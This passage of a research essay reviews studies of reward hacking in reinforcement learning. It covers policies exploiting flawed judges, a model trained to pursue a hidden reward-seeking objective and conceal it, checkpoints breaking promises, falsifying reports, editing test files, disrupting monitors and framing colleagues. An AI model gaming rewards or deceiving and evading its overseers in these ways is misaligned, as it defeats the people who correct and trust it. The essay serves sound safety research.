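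The prompts also mattered, because policies exploited flaws only when they trained on hard problems. In the first ten steps, the easily fooled judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of responses to easy ones. Because accepted responses were rarer on hard problems, GRPO gave them about 2.6 times the advantage it gave accepted responses on easy problems.

The original policy wrote empty responses only 19 times in 174,760, so Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its fine-tuning data. The three control runs without this step showed no exploitation. We can therefore use the study to predict which flaw will dominate among those a policy already exhibits, but not to estimate how often an ordinary policy would find one.

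### When nothing in the reward is hidden

Even complete knowledge of the reward may not be enough to predict what a policy learns. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) rewarded ten models for choosing the right option in multiple-choice maths questions and for using the correct format. In training, the right option was always A. The study used no learned reward model, and the reward was correct on every training example. They tested the models on 135 new questions with the right answer in random positions.

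A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the questions right, about what guessing would give. After training on the same questions with the options shuffled, it chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. A Llama model with eight billion parameters also used the shortcut of choosing A, doing so 94% of the time. The larger Qwen models remained accurate and rarely used it. The Llama model is larger than some of the models that did better, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

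The covariance rule can't distinguish these cases. The right answer to every training question is A, so choosing A and choosing the right answer have the same covariance with the reward. The forecast that a model will choose A more often is correct for every model as long as A remains the right answer. When the right answer isn't A, what each model chooses depends on how it generalises.

Some models could still solve the problems but stopped using their solutions to choose an answer. A Qwen model with three billion parameters reasoned to the right answer but picked a different option on 19% of the test questions, as measured by a program that compared the numbers, or 66%, as measured by a language-model judge. These results differ too much to establish the size of the effect, but both measures were close to zero (0% and 6%) after training on shuffled options.

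Two policies training under the same reward can also differ because of the rewards they had before. When Mishra and colleagues trained the biased models for another 200 steps on shuffled questions, some largely recovered, but others kept favouring A. On 50 questions from other subjects, two of the three runs of the smaller Qwen model still chose A about 84% of the time.

### Repairs can move a bias

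A developer who correctly identifies a bias will probably try to remove it, and must then forecast the effects of the repair too. In the length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the policy wrote shorter answers as intended but became overconfident and less accurate on trivia. They call this reward bias substitution. To explain why ordinary tests can miss it, they compare the reward changes that affect the preference data with those that affect the policy.

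Many different rewards fit the same preference data. If the confident answers in a dataset are nearly always the correct ones, a reward for confidence and a reward for correctness predict almost the same choices, and collecting more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. The best policy depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies. For the same reason, repairing a reward model can change the policy's incentives without changing the results of the usual accuracy tests.

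Many repairs estimate how much the score depends on a feature across a set of test responses, then subtract that amount. Lamparth and colleagues show that, in the simplest version, the estimated dependence on the target feature becomes exactly zero for those responses, while the dependence on every other measured feature stays the same. The repair is therefore guaranteed to pass a test on those responses, but the result may not hold for responses from the policy.

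For example, suppose a reward model gives one extra point per 100 words up to 300 words, and nothing for additional length. If the test responses all have between 100 and 300 words, a developer will correctly measure a bonus of one point per 100 words and subtract it. But if the policy writes answers of 400 to 600 words, the corrected reward model penalises every word past 300, which is a bias the original didn't have.

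Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a β of 0.02, using penalties of zero, four and eight points per 100 tokens and four random seeds for each. At the highest setting, a 300-token answer loses 24 points. This is a large penalty compared with the 2.52 points that invented details added when Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy searched a Skywork reward model of the same generation for biases. The experiment therefore shows that a strong repair can cause substitution, but it is weaker evidence about a mild one. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't change, so a team that relied on MMLU would have missed the loss of accuracy on open questions.

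Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as a shift in optimisation pressure from length to confidence. A simpler possibility is that short answers leave less room to express doubt or work through a problem, whether or not the reward model favours confidence. Sampling short answers from the original model would test this. If they were as confident and inaccurate as the trained model's answers, shortness would explain the change. Either way, the forecast would have to cover more than length, but the two explanations suggest different fixes.

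To assess a repair fully, researchers have to check whether the policy's true quality improved after optimisation and whether any other unwanted feature changed. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies of repairs and found that none reported enough evidence to answer these questions. Some of those repairs may have worked, but the published tests don't show whether they did.

Lyu and colleagues found similar evidence in their study of maths judges. They repeated four runs, each with a rule that rejected one kind of empty response. In two runs, they blocked the kind that the judge accepted most often. The policy had originally exploited a different flaw, and it exploited that flaw again. In the other two, they blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited first, and it moved to another with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports the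 same pattern, but without measurements. Better filters and a reward based on length stopped some exploits of a language-model judge but introduced others.

Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance and correctly named the new winner in three of the four runs. So researchers can sometimes forecast where a bias will move, at least from a known list of candidates. In the run they got wrong, the judge accepted 30% of responses of the predicted kind, but it accepted 26% of all responses, so writing that kind gave the policy almost no advantage.

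### Responses that nobody examined

A reading made before training covers the responses available then, but the policy's responses can become unlike any of them as it trains. Huang and colleagues give the example of a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this pattern and kept doing so until training collapsed. Their case study includes no measurements, so we don't know how large the reward for apologising was or how quickly the policy changed.

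Someone who had read that reward model correctly would have rightly forecast more apologies, but the collapse would have been harder to foresee. Presumably, apologies were associated with preferred answers in the preference data, for instance when an answer corrected a mistake, but few responses in the data apologised over and over. If so, the reward model's scores for such responses were extrapolations.

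*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives another example. By the end of training against a reward model, almost all of a policy's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model's small preference for space stories might look harmless in a test set with few of them.

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) study the problem mathematically in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*. They represent each response as a random point in a high-dimensional space and assume that its true reward depends only on its position along one hidden direction. A small neural network must first find this direction and then learn how the reward changes along it. Higuchi and colleagues prove that many of the network's units can find the direction even when training gives extra weight to high-reward examples,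 as long as the weighting isn't too extreme.

Finding the direction doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the second stage can still fit the reward badly where examples are rare. The exponential tilt moves the policy towards responses with high fitted reward, so a reward model with small errors on ordinary responses can still lead to large losses after training. An interpreter could therefore find the right internal feature and label it correctly, but be wrong about the score at values of that feature that the policy hasn't reached yet.

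Suppose a reward model gives the same, correct score to 99.9% of the starting policy's responses and overrates the remaining 0.1% by three units. Its average squared error is only 0.009. With the same reward model and the same test error, the overrated responses make up about 2% of the best policy's output when β = 1 and 96% when β = 0.3.

Higuchi and colleagues derive bounds that describe this trade-off. A smaller β lets the policy gain more from high-scoring responses but also magnifies errors in the scores. The range of safe β values shrinks further when an imperfect reward model determines which examples to emphasise. The bounds apply to a two-layer network that learns from numerical rewards and a policy that reaches the optimum exactly, so the results explain the mechanism but don't give a safe β for a language model.

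The policy can also change the ranking of flaws after someone has measured it. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues added only two kinds of empty response to the policy's fine-tuning data. The policy then wrote one kind more often, while the judge accepted the other more often. The kind the policy wrote more often dominated at first, as predicted, but in three of the four runs the kind the judge preferred had replaced it by step 300.

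In one such pair, the judge accepted the first winner 61% of the time and its rival 90%. Early on, it accepted perhaps a quarter of all responses, so both kinds did better than average. Once the first winner made up most responses, the average approached 61%, leaving that kind with no advantage while the rival was still 29 points ahead. The judge hadn't changed, and the initial measurements were correct. The rival could win only if the policy still wrote it sometimes, and in the fourth run it had disappeared. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the ranking also reversed under fixed reward models, after 200 steps, but the cause there remains unclear.

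### Reading again during training

One reply is that the reward model remains available throughout training, so a developer can sample new responses and repeat the analysis. This needn't take much sampling. Wang and colleagues used 3,200 responses for each forecast, about as many as six training steps produced at 512 per step. To forecast under the current reward model, the developer could use the responses from the last few steps, which already have scores.

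There is some evidence that a fresh reading works. Wang and colleagues' early forecasts did well even though the policies they sampled from had already been trained for hundreds of steps. The covariances they recomputed later show that old readings go out of date, but not that new ones would have predicted the rest of the run. A direct test would forecast the same stretch of training, say steps 200 to 230, once from the original responses and once from responses sampled at step 200, and compare both forecasts with what happened. No published study seems to have done this.

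Huang and colleagues tested a related idea, which is to change the reward model as the policy changes. They fed the policy's final-layer activations into the reward model and, after each step, retrained a small part of the reward model on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers, from 28.4% to 34.5%. Retraining only the reward model's final layer, without the policy's activations, gave 31.0%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

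These results support updating a reward model, but they don't show that anyone can forecast the policy by rereading the updated model. Updating may even make forecasting harder, because the reward model examined before training is no longer the one in use. The updates also use the reward model's own scores to decide which response is better, so if it overrates apologies, the new training pairs could repeat the mistake.

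*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes a method that comes closer to repeated inspection. During training, it checks the policy's responses for exploited patterns and adds a penalty for each one. The list of penalties tends to grow because some of the behaviours persist. The method can catch patterns that nobody listed in advance, but only after the policy has started to produce them.

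Reading the reward model again during training therefore gives up part of the original aim, which was to predict the policy before training it. A reading at step 200 can't help a team decide whether to start the run, and by then the team can count headers in the new responses without consulting the reward model. If headers have increased by two per response over the last 50 steps, the obvious guess is that they will keep increasing. A new reading is useful if it predicts better than that guess, for example by showing that an incentive has reversed while the number of headers is still rising.

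## Can the same reward teach different lessons?

A fresh reading at step 200 still covers only the training prompts. The objective averages both the reward and the KL penalty over those prompts. Two policies that answer every training prompt with the same probabilities do equally well on it, even if they behave quite differently on other prompts, where the penalty doesn't keep them close to the starting model. The reward determines which responses training reinforces but not why the policy writes them, and the reason affects how the policy responds to new prompts.

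The models that learned to choose A because A was always right are a simple example, and the goblins that spread beyond the Nerdy personality may be another. Reward-seeking would be harder to forecast, because a policy that does whatever it predicts its grader will reward can develop habits that no reward has reinforced, and its predictions may be wrong.

### Fifty-two invented errors

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to behave like this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They started with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and made up 52 errors that reward models might make. For example, reward models supposedly scored recipes higher if they contained chocolate, however unsuitable, and scored health advice lower if it recommended seeing a doctor.

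The first stage of training taught the model about these errors. Another Claude model wrote 522,670 documents, including news articles, company memos and paper abstracts, about a fictional Oxford study that had found the errors in reward models across the industry. The background story for the documents emphasised that users did not want the behaviours that reward models supposedly favoured. After training on the documents, the average probability that the model gave to the correct answers on multiple-choice questions about the study rose from 42% to 90%.

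Marks and colleagues used the next two stages to teach the model to exploit 47 of the errors. They held out the other five, which concerned colour words in Spanish answers, compliments in Chinese answers, extra verses about the task at the end of poems, mentions of climate change, and advice to call the emergency services in discussions of law.

To produce examples for fine-tuning, the researchers told the model to maximise its reward-model score and to plan each answer in a hidden scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the plan, leaving an ordinary question with an oddly written answer. They also dropped every conversation in which a held-out error could have applied, such as any with an answer in Spanish, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining 74,177. They then ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward rose for each of the 47 other errors that an answer exploited,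 but exploiting the five held-out errors had no effect on it. The reward fell sharply if an answer mentioned reward-model errors, which taught the model to hide what it was doing.

Marks and colleagues measured how often the model exploited an error when it had the opportunity. For the error about recipes, this would be the share of recipes containing chocolate. The table gives the averages on ordinary chat questions.

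| Stage | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The held-out behaviours became more common at every stage. During reinforcement learning they rose by 11 percentage points, compared with 4 for the rewarded behaviours. These averages combine very different behaviours, so the gap may not mean much. But all five held-out behaviours would have been missing from even a perfect list of the 47 behaviours the reward favoured.

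A second test used preferences that appeared nowhere in the documents. The model read several news articles and then answered a question about one of them. A different article in the set reported that reward models favoured, for example, the word "riveting". Other versions of that article attributed the same preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or language learners. The original model was about equally likely to adopt the preference in either case. By the end of training, the model was more likely to adopt it when the article attributed it to reward models.

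### Which stage taught the lesson?

Marks and colleagues repeated the training without the documents. The held-out behaviours then rose only from 17% to 20%, so most of the increase in the main experiment depended on what the model had read. The documents weren't sufficient by themselves, since the rate was also 20% before fine-tuning. (The researchers had put a tag in front of each document to keep its contents from leaking into ordinary conversation. Without the tag, the documents alone did make the model exploit errors more often.)

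A manual check of the fine-tuning data found that the filter had missed a few answers that exploited held-out errors. A model that already knew about the errors might have learned from these answers more easily, so Marks and colleagues trained another version with the documents and reinforcement learning but no fine-tuning. The held-out behaviours still increased.

The reward could still have reinforced the held-out errors indirectly. Nobody filtered out answers that exploited them during reinforcement learning, and an answer could exploit one of them along with several of the 47. Training would then have reinforced the held-out error too, just as it made closing summaries more common alongside headers. The covariance predictor could have forecast that part of the increase if someone had thought to count colour words in Spanish answers. Marks and colleagues point out that most of the documents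 discussed a single error, so the model had little reason to connect two errors except that reward models supposedly made both. If so, the covariance came from the policy's beliefs, and interpreting the reward could not have revealed it.

The second test gave a less clear result. For reasons Marks and colleagues don't know, even the model that had never seen the documents became somewhat more responsive to articles about reward models, though usually less so than the main model.

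The experiment also has two limitations that matter for forecasting. Besides reward models, the documents described language models that learned to exploit the reward models' errors, and a fictional follow-up study of how those language models explained themselves. The trained model may have been imitating the models it had read about. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the documents explicitly discussed the aim they wanted to instil, whereas a real model might develop such an aim without reading about it.

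The reward was also simulated. A language model checked each answer for the 47 behaviours, and a formula turned the results into a score. A real reward model would have penalised many of these answers, because real reward models don't make the invented errors. Experiments that implant a bias in a real reward model can show how much of that bias reaches the policy. This experiment shows that a policy can go beyond what its reward reinforced, but not how often ordinary training leads to that.

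### What the auditors found inside the policy

Anthropic tested whether four teams could discover the finished model's aim without knowing how it had been trained. Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, in which one document in 10,000 came from the invented world. All three found those documents and worked out what the model was doing. The fourth team could only chat with the model and failed after more than 70 researcher-hours.

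The fastest success came from one researcher, who took 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder. He gave the model a sentence describing an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which internal features became active. One of them was also active on the documents about reward-model errors, which led him to those documents. A second team with autoencoders took 31 researcher-hours. The team that agreed not to use autoencoders took 10 researcher-hours, by starting the model's response with the first words of a confession and searching the results for suspicious terms.

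Marks and colleagues later found that the fastest team hadn't needed the autoencoder. A small text-search model, given the same sentence, ranked one of the documents 20th in the collection, close enough to the top for a person to find it. But the internal features were also active when the model put chocolate in a recipe or added a verse about the task to a poem. Nothing in those texts mentions reward models, and text search usually couldn't identify them. One feature was active on 96% of ordinary chat questions at the marker where the model's answer begins.

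The auditors examined these features in the policy after training. The features are evidence that looking inside a policy can sometimes reveal the common cause of its habits, which inspecting the reward could not have done here. A forecaster could look for similar features before reinforcement learning, but would also need to know whether training would make the policy act on them. After reading the documents, Haiku knew about the errors but still exploited them at roughly its original rate.

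### A replication with a narrower result

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and released the result. Three of them also worked on the original paper, so the replication isn't fully independent, but it uses a different model and replaces reinforcement learning with DPO on pairs of answers, where the preferred answer exploited more of the errors. They again held out five errors and tried to remove every example where those errors applied.

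The model learned to exploit both the trained errors and the held-out ones. When Sheshadri and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on only the answers from the same data that scored highly under the same rule, it exploited the trained errors more often than before fine-tuning, but the held-out ones less often.

They suggest that the filter may have missed some Spanish answers without a colour word. Fine-tuning would teach the model to imitate those answers, including the lack of a colour word. DPO learns from the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer, so a pair in which neither has a colour word wouldn't teach the model to avoid one. The pair would still show that the preferred answer exploits more errors. This explanation is untested, and it doesn't account for the original experiment, where fine-tuning alone raised the held-out behaviours from 20% to 34%.

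The models also differed on preferences they first encountered in a news article. By the end of training, Haiku's extra responsiveness to reward models had grown by 11 percentage points. Llama's grew only slightly, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped, which weakens the case that Llama learned to seek reward in general. All 52 errors came from the same documents, so a model could exploit the held-out ones by learning to do what those documents describe. Haiku's result on new preferences is evidence against this narrower explanation, but Llama's results fit it about as well as they fit reward-seeking.

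Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited many different errors and when it read the documents. They used an autoencoder that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama model, so in this case a dictionary made before training was still useful afterwards. In the original model, however, the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, and someone who read its label before training would have had no reason to connect it with chocolate in recipes. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they say they can't tell whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't.

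### Measuring reward-seeking

If a policy has learned to seek reward, changing what it believes about the grader should change what it does. The grader can be a reward model, a set of tests or anything else that scores the policy's work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses this idea to measure reward-seeking.

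To change the policy's belief about what the grader prefers, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned it on invented documents, as Marks and colleagues had. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simplest, but a capable model may treat such a prompt as a test and give the answer the testers seem to want. The researchers limited the documents to what people and graders prefer, and avoided describing how AI models behave, so that the policy would have no behaviour to imitate.

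Changing one belief isn't enough, though. If a policy learns that the grader favours a certain coding style and starts to use it, it may simply have concluded that users like that style too. Højmark and colleagues saw models reason this way in early experiments. Their solution was to set the grader against someone else. They make two copies of the policy. One learns that the grader prefers a style f and users prefer the opposite, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is

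grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when users prefer f

The gap is positive when a policy follows the grader and negative when it follows users. For their main results, Højmark and colleagues converted the rates to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move. They tested three style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They also tested cases where the grader conflicted with OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional European law.

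To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please one of the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. They think its training was too weak to overcome an existing lean towards the grader. That is plausible, but it means that a small positive gap is not reliable evidence by itself. A change in the gap between two versions of a model is better evidence, because the same documents produce both figures.

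The main test used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run. When the documents set users against leadership, or either of them against the law, the gap changed comparatively little. So the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks but uncertain on others, and it was measured in only one run.

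A further experiment made the policy choose between honesty and finishing a task. The policy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its work only by using that tool. One copy of the policy had learned that the grader rewards finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. Early in the run, the first copy broke the promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. Late in the run, the rates were 87% and 9%. The difference in belief thus multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the policy could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

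The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any documents. The checkpoint therefore seems to have already behaved as if finishing the task was what counted, yet it could still be almost entirely honest once it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. Someone who had seen only one of these behaviours would have been misled about the other.

Asking the policy to explain itself would not have been a reliable substitute. In tests that put hints about a grader in the prompt, the early and late checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader at similar rates, in 30% to 32% of cases. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where nothing in the prompt or the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. For a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found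 that suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Anthropic's results suggest that an interpreter could look for reward-seeking in the policy's internals, though a policy can be aware of a grader without obeying it.

### One exploit, different lessons

Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. Both models earned rewards for code that passed its tests and learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problem. For one matter of style, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another company's model.

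None of the documents mentioned editing test files, so gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned something much broader than that trick. The comparison slightly favours gpt-oss-120b, since documents about OpenAI's graders may have less effect on a model from another developer. But Redwood had independently formed the impression that training influenced gpt-oss-120b more deeply. A shorter account by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out that a model can learn to skip difficult tests without reasoning about reward, and that a reward-seeker can behave well if it thinks good behaviour is rewarded. Reading the reward would reveal the exploit in both of Redwood's models, but it wouldn't show which model would start choosing quotation marks to suit the grader.

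In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more likely to behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with public models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained four models on hard programming problems, gave most of the reward for passing the tests, and left three ways to pass without solving the problem. In one version, the prompt described these exploits and asked the model not to use them.

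The models usually learned to cheat anyway, but what else they learned varied. The table shows the rates of bad behaviour on two unrelated tests for three of the runs with this prompt and no KL penalty.

| Model | Disrupts a monitor | Frames a colleague |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 7B | 1% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B | 7% | 27% |

The first two models had almost the same overall misalignment score, 4.0% and 4.1%, but for nearly opposite reasons. All three models had the same kind of reward and the same exploits available. These are among the most misaligned runs, and Golechha and colleagues chose the checkpoints by hand, so the figures aren't typical rates. They do show that knowing a model will learn to cheat isn't enough to predict which other bad habits it will learn.

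Chance also affects what a model learns. In another version of the experiment, the models learned about the exploits from documents rather than from the prompt. Two runs of Olmo 7B that differed only in their random seed framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time. Neither GPT-OSS model learned the exploits in this version. The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reward, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their models.

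Golechha and colleagues also noticed that with a larger KL penalty (β), models still cheated, but their written reasoning often continued as though they were trying to solve the problem. The researchers suggest that these models may have memorised the exploit without treating it as something they had decided to do, and so learned less from it about how to behave elsewhere. The evidence for this is thin. For Olmo 7B in the first version, the overall misalignment score was 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with one.

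### Changing the instructions

If how a policy interprets a behaviour affects what it learns, developers might be able to change what it learns without changing the reward. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by asking for the unwanted behaviour during training. Suppose some training answers contain code that works only on the test cases provided. A model trained on them ordinarily learns to write such code. With inoculation prompting, the developer adds a request for such code to each training prompt and leaves the request out when people use the model. Wichers and colleagues report that the model then learns less of the unwanted behaviour while still learning the useful skills.

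They also found that a request works better as an inoculation if it elicits the behaviour before training. This may be because such a request lowers the loss on a training answer, which is −log of the probability that the model gives it. If the model would write the bad code 1% of the time by default, the loss is 4.6, and training has to change the model a good deal to reduce it. If the request raises the probability to 80%, the loss is only 0.22, so the model has little left to learn except to follow the instruction.

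Wichers and colleagues showed this with fine-tuning on fixed answers. Golechha and colleagues came closer to holding a reward fixed by training Olmo 7B six times with the same reward, adding different text to the prompt each time. Some of the added text asked the model to cheat or said that cheating was acceptable, while the rest forbade cheating or called it misaligned. The model learned to cheat in all six runs, soonest when asked to and latest when told not to.

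The effect on other behaviour was unclear. The highest rates of disrupting the monitor and framing the colleague came with inoculation prompts, which are meant to lower them. But each prompt was tested in only one run, and Golechha and colleagues had seen rates differ widely between runs with identical settings. They describe their results as less clear than those of MacDiarmid and colleagues, so how well inoculation works may depend on the model or on details of training that nobody has identified yet.

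Inoculation can change when an unwanted habit appears without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with an instruction in every example telling the model that it was malicious and evil. The fine-tuned models still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions under several instructions, including a harmless one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation phrase as a learned trigger, because restoring it or a close paraphrase can bring the behaviour back. A test without the trigger would therefore miss the habit, and inoculation could appear to have worked.

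### What a forecaster needs to know about the policy

A forecaster would have to find out what the policy believes its grader rewards. Studying the reward model can't reveal this, because the beliefs come from whatever the policy has read and may be wrong. Training tends to correct a false belief on the prompts it covers. If the policy adds chocolate to its recipes and the real reward model gives them lower scores, it should stop. Nothing corrects the belief on prompts that training doesn't cover, so the belief could predict the policy's behaviour there better than the reward model does.

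In Marks and colleagues' experiment, the model listed all 52 errors when simply asked about the Oxford study by name. Few real beliefs will be so easy to draw out, and a forecaster usually won't know what to ask. Searching the policy's training data for claims about graders might help, as it helped the auditors.

How strongly the policy acts on those beliefs also matters, and the o3 checkpoints show that this can change a great deal during training. The forecaster would need to measure the grader gap at a checkpoint, on tasks similar to those of interest, because Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may seek reward when it writes code but not when it chats. They fine-tuned 36 copies of the model for each o3 checkpoint, which is much more work than scoring a few thousand responses.

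If a policy learns to use headers in long explanations, one could forecast whether it will also put them in condolence letters by making two copies of a checkpoint. One copy would be taught that graders like headers in letters and users dislike them, and the other would be taught the reverse. If the two copies wrote very different letters, the habit would depend on what the policy thinks graders want, and the next step would be to investigate its existing beliefs about letters. If they wrote similar letters, the policy might have learned a plain habit of using headers, and sampling some letters would be more informative than investigating its beliefs. No published study seems to have used the grader gap to forecast a habit like this.

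A forecast of what a policy will learn should also account for the prompts and the training method. Switching from fine-tuning to DPO, or adding a sentence to the prompt that permits an exploit, may change what the policy does elsewhere even if every reward score stays the same.

A small grader gap is also hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. On a new model, they couldn't tell whether a gap near zero meant that the policy ignored its grader or that the documents had failed to change its beliefs. More capable models might notice that someone has implanted a belief and hide how they would otherwise respond to it.
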